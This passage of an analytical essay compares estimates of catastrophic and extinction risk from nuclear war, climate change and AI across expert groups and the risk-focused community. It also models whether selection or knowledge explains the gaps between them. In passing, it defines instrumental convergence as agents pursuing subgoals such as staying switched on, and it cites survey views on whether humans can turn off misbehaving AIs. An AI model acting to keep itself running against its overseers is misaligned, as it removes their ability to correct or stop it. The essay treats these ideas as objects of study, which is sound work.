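The highest of the other estimates from the risk-focused side is about 300 times the lowest. The 2008 conference's 1% is nearly twice the nuclear experts' figure. The institute also lists a 2015 estimate of 0.005% by Pamlin and Armstrong and a 2021 figure of 1.58%, which Aird extrapolated for nuclear war's contribution to existential risk.

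### How many catastrophes would end in extinction?

Dividing the probability of extinction by the probability of catastrophe gives the share of catastrophes that would end in extinction. If the nuclear experts are right about catastrophe and Ord is right about the rest, the share is

0.1% ÷ 8% = 1/80.

| Source | Catastrophe | Extinction | Share ending in extinction |
|---|---|---|---|
| XPT nuclear experts, with Ord's figure | 8% | 0.1% | 1 in 80 |
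| XPT superforecasters | 4% | 0.074% | 1 in 54 |
| XPT nuclear experts | 8% | 0.55% | 1 in 15 |
| XPT general existential-risk experts | 7.24% | 0.7% | 1 in 10 |
| 2008 conference (a billion deaths) | 10% | 1% | 1 in 10 |

The 1 in 80 combines two sources that may not be compatible. If Ord thinks the chance of catastrophe is only 2%, the share rises to 1 in 20. But some of his 0.1% covers outcomes other than extinction, such as a permanent collapse of civilisation, and removing those would make the share smaller.

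Someone who accepts an estimate of 1 in 80 can still give an 8% chance that nuclear war will kill more than 800 million people, and could reasonably consider prevention urgent for that reason alone.

### The dispute over nuclear winter

Whether a nuclear catastrophe could lead to human extinction depends heavily on *nuclear winter*. Burning cities would produce soot. If enough of it reached the stratosphere, where rain can't wash it out, it would block sunlight for years and ruin harvests far from the fighting.

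Climate modellers led from Rutgers University estimate that famine could kill more than five billion people after a full-scale war between the United States and Russia, and more than two billion after a large war between India and Pakistan. A team at Los Alamos National Laboratory, which designs US nuclear weapons, simulated fires from a smaller war between India and Pakistan and found that too little soot would reach the stratosphere to cause a nuclear winter. The Rutgers group objects that the area the Los Alamos team simulated had too little to burn. Even five billion deaths would leave around three billion survivors, so extinction would require something more, such as a social collapse from which nobody recovers.

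A simplified example shows how this dispute affects the estimates. Suppose two people both give a 10% chance of a large nuclear war this century and differ only in how much they trust the Rutgers and Los Alamos models. They agree that if the Rutgers model is right, every such war would kill at least a tenth of humanity and one in 20 would cause extinction. They also agree that if the Los Alamos model is right, half would kill at least a tenth of humanity and one in 1,000 would cause extinction.

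| Confidence in the Rutgers modelling | Catastrophe | Extinction | Share ending in extinction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 9% | 0.40% | 1 in 22 |
| 20% | 6% | 0.11% | 1 in 56 |

Their estimates differ by a factor of 1.5 for catastrophe and almost four for extinction. The gap was also wider for extinction in the XPT, where the nuclear experts' median was twice the superforecasters' for catastrophe and more than seven times theirs for extinction. The Forecasting Research Institute suggests that the two groups disagreed more about nuclear winter than about the chance of war, and participants' written arguments support this. Some thought that even a war between India and Pakistan could cause a catastrophic winter, while others doubted that a global war would.

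Nuclear winter may not be the whole explanation, because the forecasts for engineered pathogens, which don't involve soot, had the same pattern. The superforecasters may think that people are very hard to wipe out. Participants with low estimates pointed out that a war between great powers would mostly hit the Northern Hemisphere, and that some people live on isolated Pacific islands or in the Arctic.

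One XPT team noted that most research on nuclear winter seems to come from people who have campaigned for arms control, but couldn't tell whether they began campaigning before or after their models produced frightening results. This is the same selection problem, but among the scientists who supply the evidence. Los Alamos has an interest too, since its work would be harder to defend if using its weapons meant global famine.

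### What nobody has asked

The evidence for a near-zero gap is strongest for mass death, although it comes from fewer than 30 people. On the use of nuclear weapons, the risk-focused group in the XPT was more worried, but nine people are too few to establish even the direction of a gap. On extinction, the direction depends on who represents the risk-focused community. The XPT's existential-risk experts gave slightly higher estimates than the nuclear experts, while Ord's estimate is well below the nuclear experts'.

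A broad survey could settle much of this, but nobody seems to have asked a large sample of nuclear specialists how likely a nuclear war is to end humanity. Williams and colleagues surveyed 110 specialists, but the highest threshold they asked about was 10 million deaths. The pollsters who contact nearly all US international relations scholars ask mostly about current events. In March 2026, 949 scholars answered the poll reported in Entringer Garcia Blanes, Peterson and colleagues (2026), *TRIP Snap Poll 24 Report*, and 56% thought that the US attack on Iran would make nuclear proliferation more likely. The poll had no question about nuclear use. There also doesn't seem to be a large survey of the risk-focused community about nuclear use or a war that kills 10 million people.

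Even a large survey of strategists might provide little evidence about the risk of extinction, because strategists specialize in how wars start and escalate. Survival afterwards depends on soot, crops, trade and food stores, which climate scientists, agronomists and economists study. A better survey would ask strategists for the probability of a large war, and ask those other experts how likely humanity would be to die out if one happened.

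## Measuring the gap for climate change

The best-known surveys of climate scientists didn't ask how likely warming is to kill a tenth of humanity, or everyone, so their results can't be compared directly with the risk-focused community's estimates of catastrophe. Most climate scientists who answer surveys expect severe warming, and many report grief or anxiety about it. Ord puts the chance of an existential catastrophe from climate change at only 1 in 1,000. The risk-focused community therefore sounds calmer than climate scientists, which seems to reverse the usual pattern.

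### Why the community's estimates are low

John Halstead made the most detailed case for a low estimate in *Climate change & longtermism* (2022), a supplement to MacAskill's book *What We Owe the Future*. He argues that warming above 6°C is less likely than researchers used to think, and that even extreme warming wouldn't destroy global agriculture, though it would severely harm the poorest countries. He thinks *tipping points*, thresholds beyond which part of the climate system changes abruptly or irreversibly, could add to the damage, but not enough to cause extinction.

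Some of the worst effects would also be slow. Halstead's own summary, *Climate change and longtermism*, gives a most likely sea level rise of 75 cm this century under current policy, and 10 metres over 10,000 years. The 10-metre rise would change the world's coastlines, but people would have many generations to move. According to *Summary of John Halstead's Book-Length Report on Existential Risks From Climate Change*, 19 experts vetted the report, which found the odds of climate change killing everyone to be very near zero. Experts can vet a report without agreeing with its conclusion, so this doesn't count as a survey of their views.

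*Climate change*, by the careers advice organisation 80,000 Hours, reaches a similar view. It considers each possible route to direct extinction, such as the planet becoming too hot for humans to survive, and finds none likely. The critic Émile P. Torres complained that such writing leaves readers with "a rosy picture of the climate crisis". A rebuttal quoted in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Climate Change* (2022) points out that 80,000 Hours also warns that warming could destabilise society, put millions into poverty, and worsen the threats from engineered pandemics, AI and nuclear war.

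Direct extinction may not be the main point of disagreement. A reader of 80,000 Hours' *Climate change problem profile* found its focus on direct extinction odd, because "essentially no serious researcher" thinks that has a significant chance of happening. The reader wanted more about the indirect risk, and about why 80,000 Hours thinks it is better to work directly on pandemics or AI than on a problem that makes them worse.

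### Surveys of climate scientists

The author lists of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the UN body that assesses climate research, are a convenient sampling frame for climate scientists, and three surveys have used them. *Nature* polled scientists who wrote a 2021 IPCC report on the physical science of climate change, and Scientific American's *Top Climate Scientists Are Skeptical That Nations Will Rein in Global Warming* (2021) reprints the results. The *Guardian* wrote to senior IPCC report authors in 2024. *Perceptions of carbon dioxide emission reductions and future warming among climate experts* (Wynes, Davis and colleagues, 2024) reports a survey of authors from all the IPCC's working groups.

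| Survey | Answers | Expected warming by 2100 |
|---|---|---|
| *Nature*, 2021 | 92 of 233 (about 40%) | Six in ten expect at least 3°C |
| *Guardian*, 2024 | about 380 of 843 (45%) | 77% expect at least 2.5°C |
| Wynes and colleagues, 2024 | 211 (23%) | Median 2.7°C; median 50% chance of at least 3°C |

Common Dreams reports that the *Guardian* received 383 replies, and The Irish Times' *Global temperatures to rise at least 2.5 degrees this century* (2024) reports 380, a difference too small to matter in practice.

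These forecasts are not especially pessimistic, since their median of 2.7°C is also what modellers expect if governments keep their current policies. Wynes and colleagues point out that the authors may doubt that countries will meet their pledges. Every number in the table is consistent with Halstead's conclusion about extinction.

The answers are also rough. Someone who expects warming of at most 2.7°C should put the chance of reaching 3°C below 50%, yet the median answer was 50%. The median author also expected the world to reach net zero carbon dioxide emissions in 2075, which corresponds to less than 2°C of warming in the IPCC's scenarios.

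*Nature*'s poll also found that more than 60% of respondents had felt anxiety, grief or other distress about global warming, and just under half had reconsidered major decisions, such as where to live or whether to have children. Most respondents (88%) considered global warming a crisis, and nearly as many expected to see "catastrophic impacts" in their lifetimes. But a respondent could use that phrase for a flood that kills thousands, not only for an event that kills 800 million people.

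Wynes et al. also asked respondents to guess their colleagues' average answers. The guesses correlated with respondents' own views (between 0.55 and 0.78), so people with extreme views thought they were closer to the average than they were. An individual scientist's claim that most colleagues privately expect collapse, or that hardly any do, is therefore poor evidence, and finding out what they expect would require surveying them.

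### Nordhaus's survey of 1994

In *Expert opinion on climate change* (1994), the economist William Nordhaus asked natural scientists and economists the same questions about severe damage. He interviewed 18 people and included himself as the nineteenth respondent. He called the range of the estimates "enormous", and said the same of the difference between mainstream economists and natural scientists.

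He asked how much smaller the world economy would be than it would have been without warming. Respondents considered three scenarios: 3°C of warming by 2090, 6°C by 2175, and 6°C by 2090. For each they gave a best guess, plus a low and a high estimate that they thought the true loss had a 10% chance of falling below or exceeding. Roughgarden and Schneider (1999), in *Climate Change Policy*, published 18 people's answers for two of the scenarios. The average best guesses were:

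| Group | Loss of output at 3°C by 2090 | Loss of output at 6°C by 2090 |
|---|---|---|
| Natural scientists | 13.0% | 38.5% |
| Environmental economists | 6.6% | 13.3% |
| Others, mostly mainstream economists | 1.5% | 5.5% |

(Roughgarden and Schneider give the last figure as 3.9%, but the individual answers in their table average about 5.5%, which also fits the curve they drew through those answers.) The natural scientists thus expected about nine times as much damage as the mainstream group at 3°C, and about seven times as much at 6°C.

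The groups disagreed even more about the worst outcomes. Nordhaus wrote that the eight economists from outside environmental economics saw "about one-30th" as much potential for a calamitous outcome as the natural scientists did. Roughgarden and Schneider mention a "high-consequence outcome" in the survey, a lasting loss of at least a quarter of world output, and the thirtyfold gap presumably concerns the chance of that. If so, the two sides disagree more as the stated disaster gets worse, as experts and superforecasters did about pathogens and nuclear war. Keen, Lenton and colleagues (2021), in *Economists' erroneous estimates of damages from climate change*, present the gap as a difference in expected damage, which can't be right because the best guesses differ only ninefold.

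These figures depend on very few people. The natural scientists' averages match the answers of two respondents, whose best guesses for 3°C of warming were 21% and 5%. A third scientist refused to give figures, writing, "I marvel that economists are willing to make quantitative estimates". The environmental economists' averages match three respondents, who said 16.3%, 1.9% and 1.5%. Without the 16.3% answer, that group would have resembled the mainstream economists. Schneider, who later published the data with Roughgarden, was one of the three natural scientists.

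The more worried of the two scientists came closest to estimating the chance of collapse. This respondent's high estimate for 6°C of warming by 2090 was a loss of 100%, which means a one in ten chance that such warming would wipe out the world economy. This is one person's answer about a scenario that now looks very unlikely.

Nordhaus's summary of the answers shows how the choice of average can exclude a whole discipline's answers. For his economic model, he used an average that left out the three highest and three lowest answers, and the natural scientists' answers were among the highest. When Roughgarden and Schneider put the scientists' best guesses into the model instead, the recommended carbon tax rose about sixfold.

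### Which discipline should know?

Keen and colleagues think the economists' low estimates came from bad assumptions. In 1991 Nordhaus classed 87% of US output as negligibly affected by climate because it came from sectors such as manufacturing, finance and government, where people mostly work indoors. They reply that fires and floods damage factories too, that factories need power and materials from outside, and that people can't work in places that are too hot to live in.

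They also accuse Nordhaus of misreading a 2008 survey of tipping points by Lenton, one of their co-authors. Nordhaus cited it to support a model without sharp thresholds, but Lenton had warned that several parts of the climate system could reach a tipping point this century.

These criticisms are persuasive, but they don't show that the natural scientists' numbers were right. A meteorologist knows more than an economist about the atmosphere, but not obviously more about how farmers, traders and governments would adapt. Damon Matthews, who co-wrote Wynes's survey, made a similar point about emissions, telling the Stanford Doerr School of Sustainability that policy and social change will determine how quickly they fall.

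Later surveys suggest that economists who study the climate are much more worried than the mainstream economists of 1994. In 2015 the Institute for Policy Integrity, at New York University's law school, surveyed economists who had published on climate change in highly ranked journals. They put the chance at more than 20% that 3°C of warming by 2090 would reduce global output by at least a quarter. Nordhaus had asked a similar question, so either economists had changed their minds in two decades, or those who choose to study the climate worry more than their colleagues. The institute's larger 2021 survey, answered by 738 of 2,169 economists, found that they expected the risk of catastrophic damage to rise sharply at high levels of warming.

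The economist Robert Pindyck gave several hundred climate scientists and economists the same questionnaire. He asked how likely climate change was to cut world output 50 years from now by at least 10%, 20% or 50% if governments did no more than they already planned. Many respondents put the chance of a loss of at least 20% at one in five or higher.

In *The Social Cost of Carbon Revisited*, Pindyck (2018) converted the answers into a cost per ton of carbon dioxide. He divided the value of the output that an extreme outcome would destroy by the emissions cut needed to prevent it. The climate scientists' answers implied a cost of about $300 or more per ton and the economists' about $170, compared with roughly $40 in US government estimates. When Pindyck dropped outliers and kept only respondents who were confident about their probabilities, the figure fell to between $80 and $100.

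The 1.8-fold gap between the two professions is far smaller than the ninefold gap in Nordhaus's survey, but the first is in estimates of cost and the second is in estimates of probability. Scientists could estimate a higher cost because they expect larger losses, discount the future less, or think a smaller cut in emissions would be enough.

Lost output also doesn't measure deaths. If the world economy grows by 2% a year, it will be about 3.6 times its 2026 size in 2090. Losing a quarter of that would leave it 2.7 times as large as in 2026. The loss would still be enormous, and the global figure could hide famines in poor countries that contribute little to world output. But an economist could give a loss of that size a 20% chance and still agree with Halstead about extinction.

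### *Climate Endgame* and its critics

*Climate Endgame* (Kemp, Xu and colleagues, 2022) argues that low estimates of the worst outcomes don't deserve much trust if nobody has studied those outcomes properly. The lead author, Luke Kemp, also co-wrote *Democratising Risk*, and his ten co-authors include Lenton and other prominent climate scientists, so the paper doesn't belong neatly to either side of the comparison.

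Kemp and colleagues say that IPCC reports give less coverage to warming of 3°C or more than its likelihood justifies. They attribute this to the focus on the Paris Agreement's targets of 1.5°C and 2°C, a culture in which scientists avoid sounding alarmist, and the difficulty of studying how one crisis sets off another. They cite a review of 2,143 papers on climate and health, only 9% of which discussed more extreme health effects or wider crises such as famine and conflict.

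They give four reasons to worry:

- Climate change contributed to the collapse or transformation of earlier societies, and played a role in each of the five great mass extinctions.
- It could trigger other disasters, such as wars and epidemics.
- Many smaller strains, such as lost land, food shortages and economic damage, could combine until whole systems fail.
- It could leave humanity too weak to recover from something else, such as a nuclear war.

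With fairly high emissions and population growth, about two billion people would live in places with an average annual temperature above 29°C by around 2070, compared with 30 million today. The chance that the four main maize-growing regions lose more than a tenth of their harvest in a given year rises from 7% at 2°C of warming to 86% at 4°C.

Kemp and colleagues don't estimate the probability of collapse or extinction, and none of these figures provides such an estimate. Losing a tenth of the maize harvest year after year would be terrible for people who already struggle to buy food. For it to kill a tenth of humanity, trade, food stocks and switching crops would all have to fail too. Kemp and colleagues reply, in effect, that researchers should be studying exactly these failures.

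In a published comment, Burgess and colleagues objected that climate research already gives too much attention to an implausibly high emissions scenario. Wynes and colleagues note that the IPCC now treats its worst-case emissions as implausible. Kemp's team replied that extreme climate change covers more than one scenario, because feedbacks in the climate system could produce high warming from moderate emissions. Halstead denied in an online discussion that climate science ignores warming above 3°C.

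Both sides can be partly right. Researchers may have simulated a very hot world many times and still know little about how its governments and food markets would behave. Kemp and colleagues' case is strongest on this social and economic response, and it counts against confident estimates, whether high or low, including Halstead's "negligible" risk.

### Is the gap really reversed?

The most convincing explanation is that the two groups are talking about different outcomes. Suppose a climate scientist gives warming of at least 3°C a 50% chance and accepts Ord's estimate of a 1 in 1,000 chance of existential catastrophe from climate change. If all of that risk comes from warming of at least 3°C, her estimates imply that such warming would carry a 1 in 500 chance of existential catastrophe. She can believe this and still call climate change a crisis, worry deeply about it and decide not to have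 children.

The groups may also attribute the same deaths to different causes. In a list of risks like Ord's, a nuclear war that starts over failing harvests would naturally count as nuclear war, while a climate scientist might reasonably attribute it to climate change. The effect on the estimates could be large. Ord's figures for AI, engineered pandemics and nuclear war add up to about 13%. If warming were responsible for only a hundredth of that, its indirect contribution would be 0.13%, more than the 0.1% he lists for climate change itself.

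Differences between disciplines probably explain some of the remaining gap. Nordhaus's and Pindyck's surveys both suggest that natural scientists expect worse damage than economists do when asked the same questions. Disciplines disagree much less about temperature. In the survey by Wynes and colleagues, the median estimate of the chance of reaching 3°C was 60% among authors who work on impacts and adaptation and 40% among those who work on reducing emissions, but the groups didn't differ significantly on the other three questions. The disciplines therefore seem to disagree mainly about how much harm a given amount of warming would cause.

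Selection could also produce a reversed gap, because people choose which danger to work on. Suppose 100 people put the risk from climate change at 1% and the risk from AI at 0.1%, and another 100 swap those figures. If everyone works on the danger they think is greater, the AI group's climate estimate will be a tenth of the climate group's.

There are signs of this kind of sorting. 80,000 Hours publishes its profiles to help people compare problems before choosing a career, so readers who accept its ranking will tend to go into AI or biosecurity. Halstead calls climate change one of the most important problems in the world but ranks others, including engineered viruses, above it. Meanwhile, two thirds of the scientists in *Nature*'s survey said they engage in climate advocacy. The Irish Times reported that 52% of respondents under 50 in the *Guardian*'s survey expected at least 3°C of warming,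 compared with 38% of those over 50. Perhaps worried students have been more likely to enter climate science since the danger became widely known, though younger scientists may simply trust governments less.

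## Testing whether selection or knowledge explains the gap

Sorting by belief may explain why AI safety workers sound so calm about climate change. It could also produce the whole fivefold gap over AI between the summit and ESPAI, even if beliefs only moderately affected which careers people chose. It is harder to show that sorting did produce the gap, because most of the evidence fits a knowledge explanation about as well.

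### How much selection the gap requires

A simple model shows how strong selection would have to be to explain the gap. In log-odds (the natural logarithm of the odds), ESPAI's median of 5% is −2.94 and the summit's 25% is −1.10, a difference of 1.85.

Suppose AI researchers' log-odds follow a normal distribution (a bell curve) with a mean *μ* of −2.94 and a standard deviation *σ* of 2. This is fairly close to the real answers. It implies a mean probability of 13.4%, compared with 14.4% for ESPAI's question about the next 100 years, and puts 35% of researchers at 10% or more, compared with an actual 41%.

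Suppose also that a researcher with log-odds *x* joins the risk-focused community with a chance proportional to e^(*kx*). If *k* is zero, beliefs make no difference, and larger values mean stronger selection. Multiplying the field's bell curve by this factor gives the distribution of the people who join:

exp(−(*x* − *μ*)² / 2*σ*²) × exp(*kx*).

Completing the square turns the combined exponent into

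−(*x* − *μ* − *kσ*²)² / 2*σ*² + a constant.

This is a bell curve of the same width, with its centre moved up by *kσ*². If the variance *σ*² is 4, moving the centre up by 1.85 requires a *k* of about 0.46. Doubling a person's odds adds ln 2 to *x*, so it multiplies their chance of joining by 2^0.46, or about 1.38. Selection alone therefore moves the median from 5% to 25% if each doubling of the odds raises the chance of joining by about 38%.

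With selection of that strength, a researcher who puts the risk at 50% is about eight times as likely to join as one who puts it at 1%. An eightfold difference seems modest for a career devoted to preventing the event. But the result depends on how much researchers in the field disagree, because selection can create only a small gap when their estimates are similar.

| Standard deviation of the field's log-odds | Rise in the chance of joining with each doubling of the odds | Chance of joining at 50%, relative to 1% |
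|---|---|---|
| 1 | 260% | about 4,800 times |
| 1.5 | 77% | 43 times |
| 2 | 38% | 8 times |
| 3 | 15% | 2.6 times |

None of this proves that selection caused the gap. If beliefs had no effect on who joined, but every member then learned something that multiplied their estimated odds of catastrophe by 6.3, their log-odds would rise by 1.85 and form exactly the same bell curve as under selection. Researchers could not distinguish the two explanations with a single survey of both groups, however many people answered it.

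An outsider who starts at 5% should move to 25% if the whole gap comes from sound knowledge, and stay at 5% if it all comes from selection. If knowledge accounts for half of the gap in log-odds, they should move to about 12%.

The model correctly predicts the summit attendees' mean estimate of 34%, but it also predicts that about 18% of them, or ten or eleven people, would answer below 5%, and none did. People with such low estimates may almost never join or get invited, which would be a stronger form of selection than the model assumes. Or members' estimates may converge after years of talking to one another.

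### Do people who have thought about the risk give higher estimates?

If the arguments raise people's estimates, researchers who have thought more about the subject should give higher ones. They did in ESPAI 2023, where Grace and colleagues report a median of 9% for extinction or disempowerment among respondents who had given "a lot" or "a great deal" of thought to the question, compared with 5% among those who had given it little. In log-odds, that difference is about a third of the distance between 5% and 25%.

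A second comparison in the same appendix reports a much larger gap, which can't be right. It gives 71% as the share of respondents who put the chance of an extremely bad outcome above 10% among those who had thought a lot about the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines, compared with 34% among those who had thought little. But another table gives both groups a median of 5% for that outcome, and only 38% of all respondents gave it 10% or more.

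The likeliest explanation is that two figures in the column for the more thoughtful group have changed places. The table gives 41% as the share of that group with a high estimate for an extremely *good* outcome. Swapping the 71% and the 41% makes everything fit:

| Gave the outcome more than a 10% chance | Had thought little | Had thought a lot |
|---|---|---|
| Extremely good | 68% | 71% |
| Extremely bad | 34% | 41% |

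Respondents who had thought a lot were slightly more likely to take both extremely good and extremely bad outcomes seriously. The AGI conference attendees in Müller and Bostrom's survey showed the same tendency much more strongly. People who have thought more seem to believe AI could do more, whether good or bad, but they seem only slightly more pessimistic.

Even this small difference may not come from knowledge. Grace and colleagues point out that people who are already worried may think about the danger more.

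By contrast, people with more experience in AI itself were less likely to give extremely bad outcomes at least a 5% chance. The share who did was 57.8% overall, but 54.4% among people with at least five years in their current field, 51.4% with at least ten, and 48% with at least twenty. Knowing AI well doesn't seem to raise estimates, so if knowledge does raise them, it must be knowledge of the arguments about risk. Age could also explain the pattern, because younger researchers entered the field when warnings about AI were already common.

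### Familiarity with safety research

Field tested knowledge more directly by asking his 111 respondents how well they knew four terms from the AI safety literature. One was *instrumental convergence*, the tendency of agents with quite different goals to pursue the same subgoals, such as staying switched on. Another was *scalable oversight*, which means methods for supervising AI systems more capable than their supervisors. For the first term, 63% of respondents had never heard of it or had only heard of it, and for the second, 58%. (Field also writes that only 21% had heard of instrumental convergence, but 21% is the share who knew it at least fairly well.)

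People who knew AI safety terms were more worried. Of those familiar with scalable oversight, 15% agreed that humans can always just turn off badly behaved AIs, compared with 41% of those unfamiliar with it. Familiarity with instrumental convergence correlated at −0.23 with the view that people overstate catastrophic risks. Field concludes that scepticism may come more from not knowing the literature than from rejecting its premises.

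A correlation of −0.23 is weak. Its square, about 5%, is the share of the variation in opinion associated with familiarity. The direction of cause is unclear, because someone who finds the subject silly has little reason to learn its vocabulary. The terms also come from the risk-focused community's literature, so knowing them partly reflects contact with that community. The most concerned respondents knew more of these terms but slightly less than others about standard machine learning concepts.

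The few safety researchers in the sample could account for most of the correlation. They made up 9.3% of respondents, which would be eight people if the sample was 86, the total that fits Field's percentages for the different careers. Their average answers imply a correlation of about −0.4 between being a safety researcher and thinking the risks overstated. Suppose being a safety researcher also has a correlation of 0.5 with knowing the term, which is only a guess. Multiplying the two gives a correlation of −0.2 between knowing the term and thinking the risks overstated. That is almost the correlation Field found, and it could arise even if knowing the term made no difference among academics or among engineers. Rerunning the analysis without the safety researchers would show whether this happened.

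### Attempts to change people's minds

Experiments can avoid the problem of who chooses to read what. Field included a small one, in which software assigned each respondent at random to one of four short readings:

- an essay by Stuart Russell summarising the fear that advanced AI will pursue the wrong goals;
- Bill Joy's *Why the Future Doesn't Need Us*, a warning mostly about other technologies;
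- part of Leopold Aschenbrenner's *Situational Awareness*, which describes a vivid near-future scenario;
- a *WIRED* article on preventing the misuse of AI, which mentions neither AGI nor extinction and served as the baseline.

Respondents rated the same nine statements before and after reading. Concern rose slightly, but Field found no statistically significant effect. He also found no clear difference between the readings, although respondents found Russell's the most convincing. Field takes this as a sign that experts' worldviews are hard to shift.

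The experiment was too small to show that. Only 87 people got past the reading, or about 22 for each text. With groups that small, a comparison of final ratings would reliably detect only differences of about one point or more on the five-point scale. Safety researchers and academics were 1.7 points apart on whether people overstate the risks. Comparing each person's ratings before and after the reading is more sensitive, but it could still miss an effect a quarter the size of that gap. Less than five minutes of reading is also a poor substitute for the years a safety researcher spends on the subject.

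More exposure to the arguments did change some people's estimates at a Harvard event in March 2026. Nate Soares, the president of MIRI, spoke for about 13 minutes on his book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Greg Kestin, a Harvard physicist, then questioned him and raised counterarguments for about 35 minutes, and the audience asked questions at the end. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, which Soares and Kestin wrote together, reports that 89 of roughly 180 attendees gave estimates both before and after. Their mean estimate of the chance of extinction or severe disempowerment rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. The median rose from the 40–60% range to the 60–80% range, but that exaggerates the change, because 61% of respondents gave the same answer both times.

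| How much they had heard about the arguments | People | Raised their estimate | Lowered it | Mean change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 points |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 points |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 points |
| Expert level | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 points |

Newcomers would move the most if the arguments carry real information that others have already absorbed, but also if newcomers were the easiest to persuade of anything. No comparison group heard, for example, a confident sceptic for an hour, and some people may have felt they ought to give a higher number after listening to Soares.

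The estimates people gave before the event fit the knowledge explanation less well. People who knew the arguments well arrived with estimates no higher than those of people who had barely heard them. If learning the arguments raises estimates a lot, the well-informed should have started higher. But differences in who chose to attend might hide such a link. Someone who knows little about AI risk probably wouldn't spend an evening on a book with that title unless they were worried, whereas someone who knows the subject might come to argue.

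The XPT was the most serious attempt to transfer knowledge from one group to another, but neither specialists nor superforecasters changed their estimates much after months of paid argument. If the specialists knew something decisive, they should have been able to explain it, though the format may have made that harder. In comments under the Forecasting Research Institute's announcement, one participant recalled waiting more than a week for feedback, by which time they had forgotten the topic. Another had wanted to set up calls to discuss the disagreements in depth.

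The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* describes a later, more intensive project with 22 experts and generalist forecasters who disagreed about the danger AI poses over the next century. The worried and the sceptical participants were roughly 20 percentage points apart on existential catastrophe. The disagreement shrank when they considered the next thousand years and a wider set of disasters, including a major fall in population or very low well-being, with a median of 30% among the sceptics and 40% among the worried. Since the two groups nearly agree about the distant future, the gap probably doesn't come from one fact that the sceptics have missed. The groups seem to differ more on how soon things could go wrong and how bad they would get.

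### How large are selection effects elsewhere?

The XPT's records allow another rough test, because 42% of its experts had attended an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9% of its superforecasters. The next step would be to compare the forecasts of attendees and non-attendees within each group, but the institute doesn't seem to have published that comparison.

The shares still limit how much attendance can explain. The median expert gave a 6% chance of human extinction from any cause by 2100, and the median superforecaster gave 1%, so the experts' odds were 6.3 times as high. If attendance were the only thing that mattered, and medians behaved like averages of log-odds, a 33-point difference in attendance could produce the whole gap only if attendees' odds were about 270 times those of other participants (6.3^(1/0.33)), which is hard to believe. If attendees' odds were ten times as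 high, attendance would explain about 40% of the gap.

People can be worried without ever going to a meetup, so this doesn't rule out selection by other routes. XPT participants who gave higher estimates for AI also tended to give higher estimates for pathogens and nuclear weapons. This favours an explanation broader than knowledge of a particular field, because knowing a lot about neural networks shouldn't make anyone more afraid of nuclear war.

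One commenter on the tournament suggested that personality might explain the correlation. Signing up to debate catastrophic risks with strangers was a more unusual choice for a working scientist than for a superforecaster, and 51% of the experts dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters. The scientists who stayed may have been unusually open to unorthodox ideas. The commenter proposed giving everyone a standard personality test, which would be cheap. The correlation could also come from a shared view of how fragile humanity is, or from a general tendency to give high or low estimates.

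AI timelines offer a comparison that has little to do with fear. AI Impacts' *Group Differences in AI Predictions* sorts MIRI's collection of public predictions of human-level AI by who made them. For predictions made since 2000, the median date was 2033 among AGI researchers, 2051 among other AI researchers, 2031 among futurists and 2101 among everyone else. The groups are small, with 13 statements by AGI researchers, 16 by other AI researchers and six from each of the remaining groups, according to AI Impacts' *Selection bias from optimistic experts*.

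Grace (2015), in *Why do AGI researchers expect AI so soon?*, found that about 85% of the AGI researchers in her data expected human-level AI sooner than the median AI researcher did. She considered three explanations. People who think AGI is near are more likely to work on it, people who work on it may see progress before others do, and people are usually too optimistic about their own projects. She found it hard to imagine that the first had no effect. But she also found that all three would produce similar distributions of predictions, and that all three roughly fit the data.

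In the selection model, 82% of the risk-focused community would have a higher estimate of catastrophe than the median AI researcher, which is close to the 85% for timelines. Relative to the spread of opinion, the gap over catastrophe is therefore about as large as the gap over timelines between two neighbouring branches of AI. Gaps of this size evidently arise between research communities even when neither is especially alarmed.

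AI Impacts' *Selection bias from optimistic experts* argues that the bias from selection is probably no larger than the gap between the forecasts of AGI researchers and other AI researchers, which is about two decades. By the same reasoning, selection would change catastrophe estimates by at most a factor of five, the size of the gap in those estimates. This limit isn't strict. If AGI researchers knew about obstacles that others overlooked, that knowledge would make their forecast dates later, so the bias from selection would have to be larger than the gap.

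### Selection among arguments

The forecaster Nuño Sempere thinks selection affects arguments as well as people. A small, intelligent community has spent years developing arguments that AI will be catastrophic, and no community has put the same effort into finding arguments against. Anyone who reads everything on the subject will therefore find the case for danger better developed, whether or not it is true.

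He quotes a fellow forecaster who compares this with Christian apologetics. Apologists have an answer to every common objection and feel that they win their debates, partly because few unbelievers make a career of arguing back. Someone whose first reaction to AI risk is that the odds are one in a million will usually work on something else. If a worried researcher asks such a person for reasons, the improvised answers will probably be weak, though they might have been much stronger if the sceptic had spent years on the question.

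An invented example shows how large the effect could be. Suppose ten sound considerations each multiply the odds of catastrophe by 1.5 and ten others each divide them by 1.5, so that together they cancel out. If a motivated community has found nine of the ten that raise the odds, while occasional critics have found only four of the ten that lower them, a reader who weighs every published argument perfectly will multiply their odds by 1.5^5, or about 7.6. This is more than enough to raise an estimate from 5% to 25%.

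This weakens the evidence from ESPAI and from Harvard. Even if studying the arguments does raise people's estimates, the rise might occur because most of the available arguments are for worrying. An outsider would need to know whether informed people are more worried, and whether anyone has searched equally hard for reasons to worry less.

Sempere also notes that people who move to the San Francisco Bay Area often become more worried about AI, and he attributes much of this to social pressure from leaders who treat high estimates as the rational ones. He argues that taking people away from their normal surroundings makes them more receptive to unusual beliefs, whether true or false. He bases this partly on his own time at a rationality camp for teenagers, and he warns that his experience may not generalise. He objects to estimates of 70% or more within a lifetime, but still puts his own estimate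 of catastrophe at around 10%.

Rob Bensinger, who ran the 2021 survey of safety researchers, replied under Sempere's essay that most effort against the idea of AI risk has indeed been shallow, but that he thought people in the community search for flaws in their own arguments far more than apologists do. He also thought an imbalance in effort matters less now that the subject is older, because the thousandth argument is much less likely to change the overall assessment than the tenth. In the example above, the bias disappears once each side has found nine considerations.

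Bensinger thinks social pressure pushes people away from believing in catastrophe more strongly than towards it. The idea that machines might kill everyone sounds like science fiction, and he found it hard to take seriously until he had spent a long time on it among people willing to discuss it. On this view, the Bay Area frees newcomers from the ridicule they would meet elsewhere more than it distorts their judgement.

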